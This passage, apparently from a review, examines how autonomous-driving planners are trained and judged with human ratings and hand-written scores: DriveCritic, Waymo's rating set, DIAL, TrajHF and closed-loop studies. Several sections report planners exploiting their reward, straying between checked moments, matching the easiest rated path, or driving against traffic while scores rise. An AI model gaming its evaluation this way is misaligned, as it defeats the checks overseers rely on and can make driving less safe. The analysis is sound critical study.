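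The dataset has 5,730 pairs, but people labelled only some of them. The paper's main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs, after discarding the ones that were too ambiguous. For the 4,564 training pairs, the team assumed that the human drive was better when lane keeping was at stake, and had the language model GPT-5 label the others. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, also called DriveCritic, to choose between plans. Agreement with the author's choices on the test pairs was as follows:

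| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| NAVSIM score, second version | 41.4% |
| GPT-5, without further training | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

The figure for the NAVSIM score is low partly because the team looked for pairs that the score was likely to get wrong. Always choosing the human drive would have agreed with the author 78.2% of the time, slightly more than DriveCritic did. A judge of new plans can't use that rule, because the human drive isn't labelled. But the result means that DriveCritic could have got most of its accuracy by recognising human-looking driving, without learning how to weigh safety against progress.

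The pairs that differed only in progress are more informative about the trade-off. The author preferred the slower human drive in 304 of 503 of them (60.4%), although the score had flagged nothing unsafe in the faster one. GPT-5 agreed with the author on 82% of these pairs when its instructions included the author's labelling guidelines. Much of the disagreement may therefore have been about what the author was looking for. Song and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't measure whether a second person would agree.

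A change in how the second version is computed may fix some of the errors. According to *PlanWAM* (2026), if the human driver scores zero on a criterion, every plan gets full marks on it. A plan then loses no points for a sensible swerve out of the lane, but neither does a plan that swerves carelessly in the same scene.

DriveCritic evaluates driving plans but doesn't drive the car. Nobody in the study trained a car on its choices, so the study provides no evidence about whether a planner could exploit those choices or whether following them would make driving safer.

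### Waymo's human ratings

Waymo has published a larger set of human judgements, which Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WOD-E2E*. It contains 4,021 clips, about 12 hours in total, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. The set partly addresses the scarcity of dangerous moments in ordinary clips.

For each clip, a program proposes up to 64 five-second paths and narrows them to about a dozen. Trained raters pick three, including at least one good one, and score each out of 10. They start from 10 and subtract points for faults:

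| Fault | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Unsafe, such as a collision or near miss | 2 |
| Illegal | 2 |
| Reacts too late | 2 |
| Brakes unnecessarily or too cautiously | 1 |
| Inefficient, such as hesitating | 1 |

One safety fault therefore loses as many points as needless braking and hesitation together. Raters can subtract more when a path has several faults, so the real ratio may be steeper. But the basic ratio comes from Waymo's instructions, much as the label strengths in DROPJ came from the engineer. The ratings show how people apply that ratio, but not which ratio they would choose.

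To score a new plan, a program compares it with the three rated paths at three and five seconds. Let $s$ be a path's rating and $e$ the plan's distance from it divided by the allowed distance, using whichever of the sideways and lengthwise figures is larger. The plan earns

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(e-1,\,0)}$$

At 40 km/h or more, a plan loses no points at three seconds if it is within 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind. A plan 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 scores about 6.3. The program takes the best result among the three paths, averages the scores for the two moments, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

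These tolerances are large compared with the gaps that matter for safety. If the best path passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, a plan that passes 0.9 metres closer can get the same score. The minimum score of 4 also removes differences between bad plans. A plan that turns right when all three rated paths turn left gets 4, as does one that exactly follows a path rated 1.

### Training on the ratings

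Training directly on this rating score raises it. Xu and colleagues report 7.99 for Poutine, which was trained with the score as its reward. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues credit the choice of reward for the difference, but the two models also used different training data.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. Its method, DIAL, generates two plans for each of eight manoeuvres, including turning, changing lanes, accelerating and slowing down. It scores all 16 plans and makes the model more likely to produce the better ones. If the plans were nearly identical, their scores would be too, and the model would have little to learn from.

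The team trained on 338 rated sequences and tested on another 100. The average score on the test sequences rose from 7.70 to 8.21, just above the 8.13 that the recorded drives scored on the rated scenes. The true gain may be a little smaller, because they used the same 100 sequences to choose when to stop training.

Lu and colleagues also identified two ways for a model to exploit the score. The program checks only two moments, so the planned path can stray between them. It also counts only the best of the three comparisons, so the model can learn to aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. They therefore checked the plan every second during training and replaced the maximum with an average weighted towards the higher-rated paths. With the original reward, the test score peaked at 7.99. Checking more moments alone did not raise the peak, but using the new average alone raised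 it to 8.15.

Exploitation still occurred in a version that generated all 16 plans for one predicted manoeuvre. Its score on the training sequences kept rising to 8.16, while its test score fell from a peak of 7.86. DIAL's main results are open-loop and don't separate safety from progress, so its higher score could come from fewer near misses, less hesitation or a closer match to the rated paths.

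*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the highest score published so far on Waymo's hidden test set, 8.135. Its model, Alpamayo 1.5, writes out its reasoning before it plans. Seo and Joa added a controller that adjusts how strongly the reasoning affects the path. In a separate closed-loop simulator, the controller raised the number of scenes completed without an at-fault collision or road departure from 252 to 262 out of 300, and collisions fell from 13 to 7.

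But Seo and Joa trained the controller they used in the simulator to match recorded drives, not human ratings. The improvement is encouraging for the model, but it doesn't show that higher rated quality carries over to closed-loop driving. They also don't report progress separately, so some of the improvement could have come from slower driving.

### Teaching a car to be more aggressive

TrajHF, by contrast, uses human feedback to make a car less cautious. Li, Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describe it in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They began with moments when a human driver took over from the car. They sorted these into six groups, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", which helped them write rules and train models to find similar situations in a much larger collection of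 drives.

A program then marked when the defining action began, such as a change of speed or direction, and people checked a random sample. The dataset has 4,489 clips of driving labelled "aggressive", such as overtaking through the oncoming lane. People's takeovers guided the search for examples, but no one compared pairs of clips to produce the training reward.

The planner is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a four-second path remains. During fine-tuning, it produces eight paths for each scene. Each path's reward depends on its distance from the path that the aggressive driver took:

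$$R = -\tfrac12 d_{\text{average}} - \tfrac12 d_{\text{end}}$$

Here $d_{\text{average}}$ measures the gap along the whole path and $d_{\text{end}}$ measures the gap at its end. The program makes paths with above-average rewards more likely. A second term in the training formula penalizes large departures from the planner's original behaviour.

The reward contains no penalty for collisions or close passes. If the aggressive driver left a small gap to an oncoming car, copying that gap earns the highest reward. Safety therefore depends on how well the recorded drivers judged risk and on what the planner keeps from its earlier training. The term that preserves this training probably adds little protection at the strength the team chose, since removing it changed the average distance from the aggressive drives by less than 1%.

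The team compared reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training on the same clips. Lower distances are better:

| Measure | Original planner | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from aggressive drives | 1.49 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Average distance from normal drives | 1.04 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| Judged at least as aggressive as the original | – | 65% | 75% |

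For the last row, five professional annotators compared plans in 199 scenes without knowing which planner had made them. Ties count as successes, so the 75% figure means that annotators judged the original planner more aggressive about a quarter of the time. The researchers also picked scenes in which the original planner was far from the desired style, which left more room for improvement. Still, the style clearly changed. In one example, the original planner stayed behind slower road users, while the tuned one used the oncoming lane to pass them.

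The tuned planner also got closer to normal drives, but the reason is less clear. Its eight paths became more alike, which can reduce their average error even if the best path gets worse, and the best path's error did rise from 0.37 to 0.58.

Li and colleagues report a NAVSIM score of 94.0 as evidence that the planner remains safe. But that score comes from a separate version, trained without Li Auto data, that picked its final plan from 100 candidates. The paper gives no collision or road-departure figures for the planner after it learned to drive aggressively. The style tests are also open-loop, so nobody checked what would happen after the car pulled into the oncoming lane.

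The *StyleDrive* benchmark (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labels nearly 30,000 scenes as aggressive, normal or conservative, mostly using rules and a vision-language model. Its version of the NAVSIM score adjusts style-dependent parts, such as comfort, to the requested style but leaves the safety parts unchanged. A similar test of TrajHF's tuned planner would show whether the extra aggression made it less safe. The adjustable driving policy from Surmann and colleagues would need the same test at every setting.

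### When the car keeps driving

The best evidence on closed-loop driving comes from models trained on the hand-written NAVSIM score or a close variant. This training uses no human preferences, but it shows what can happen even when the reward puts safety first. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared several planners before and after such training.

They first confirmed that the original score largely misses driving against traffic. In 42 pairs of otherwise matched plans, one plan in each pair drove an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, yet the scores were practically identical. Training made this problem worse for some models. The smaller version of a planner called ReCogDrive improved its score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and its planned paths became much less steady. Another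 planner, NoRD, improved on most measures.

Then Zhu and colleagues let the models replan every half second in 288 difficult scenes. They tried two ways of moving the car. In one, a simulated controller steered it towards the planned path, which smoothed out abrupt movements. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan said it should be. For a model called Qwen-Drive, the number of scenes with a road departure changed as follows:

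| How the simulator moves the car | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Controller follows the plan | 66 | 27 |
| Playback | 26 | 111 |

Training greatly improved safety in the first case and made it far worse in the second. In earlier playback tests, most of the trained model's plans had the car slowing down. But each new plan raised the speed again, by an average of about 2.2 metres per second above the previous one, and in many scenes the car never slowed as planned.

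Playback is the less realistic test, because real cars have controllers too. The reversal is still a serious problem for anyone moving a model to another vehicle, because the apparent safety gain depended on the software that carries out the plan. NoRD and one other method improved under both tests.

These safety gains did not generally reduce progress. In open-loop tests on the newer benchmark's original scenes, Qwen-Drive's compliance with the drivable area rose from 0.887 to 0.940 and its progress from 0.829 to 0.839. But comfort declined, and a measure of how smoothly successive plans fit together fell from 0.813 to 0.342. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) found similar drops in this measure, which the training reward had left out.

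The score counts progress as zero whenever the car crashes or leaves the road, so a car that drives more slowly but more safely can still score higher on progress. NoRD's plans became slower and shorter after training, but its reported progress went up because more of them stayed safe.

*DriveReward* (2026) reports mixed results. Its reward model learned to predict the NAVSIM score from examples, and a driving model trained on those predictions improved from 40.2 to 51.4 on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. The study also used the reward model to improve existing planners, which became safer but slightly less efficient.

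*Beyond the Benchmark* (November 2026) adapts released driving models to new vehicles. A model trained on a reward for individual plans succeeded in 78.1% of closed-loop tests, compared with 82.2% for the released model. Its plans contained a small offset that the car repeated every time it replanned. When training also updated the car's position and speed after each plan, success rose to 95.2%. But when the researchers skipped an earlier stage of learning from recorded drives, the same training led to only 84.8% success. The car stalled in 14.1% of those tests, a loss of progress that collision counts alone would not have shown.

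### Physical vehicles and robots

*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) is the clearest example with a real vehicle, though it uses human takeovers instead of comparisons. A person supervised the car as it learned and took over when necessary. During the first 10,000 steps, the car drove almost at random and needed frequent help. By 80,000 steps it could complete its training route alone, and it then drove a second route where it had to pass a stationary vehicle.

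This test is fully closed-loop, and the study measures safety as well as success. But a takeover, like a demonstration, shows the car what to do, so the result is weak evidence about learning from comparisons. Two routes are also far too few to estimate how often the car would crash.

The closest physical evidence for learning from preferences comes from Cosner and colleagues' slow four-legged robot, but a written safety rule limited its movements throughout. Waymo's robotaxis have a measured crash rate on public roads, but the company's paper on human ratings doesn't say that those cars learned from such ratings, so the crash rate can't be used as evidence for the method.

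Tests on real roads would also show whether a learned reward depends on how its training scenes looked. Kazantzidis and colleagues found this dependence when they recoloured both the road and the grass in their racing game. In a first road study, researchers could run the same car on the same routes with two different rewards and a safety driver on board. They could record close passes, takeovers and journey times separately, without having to wait for crashes.
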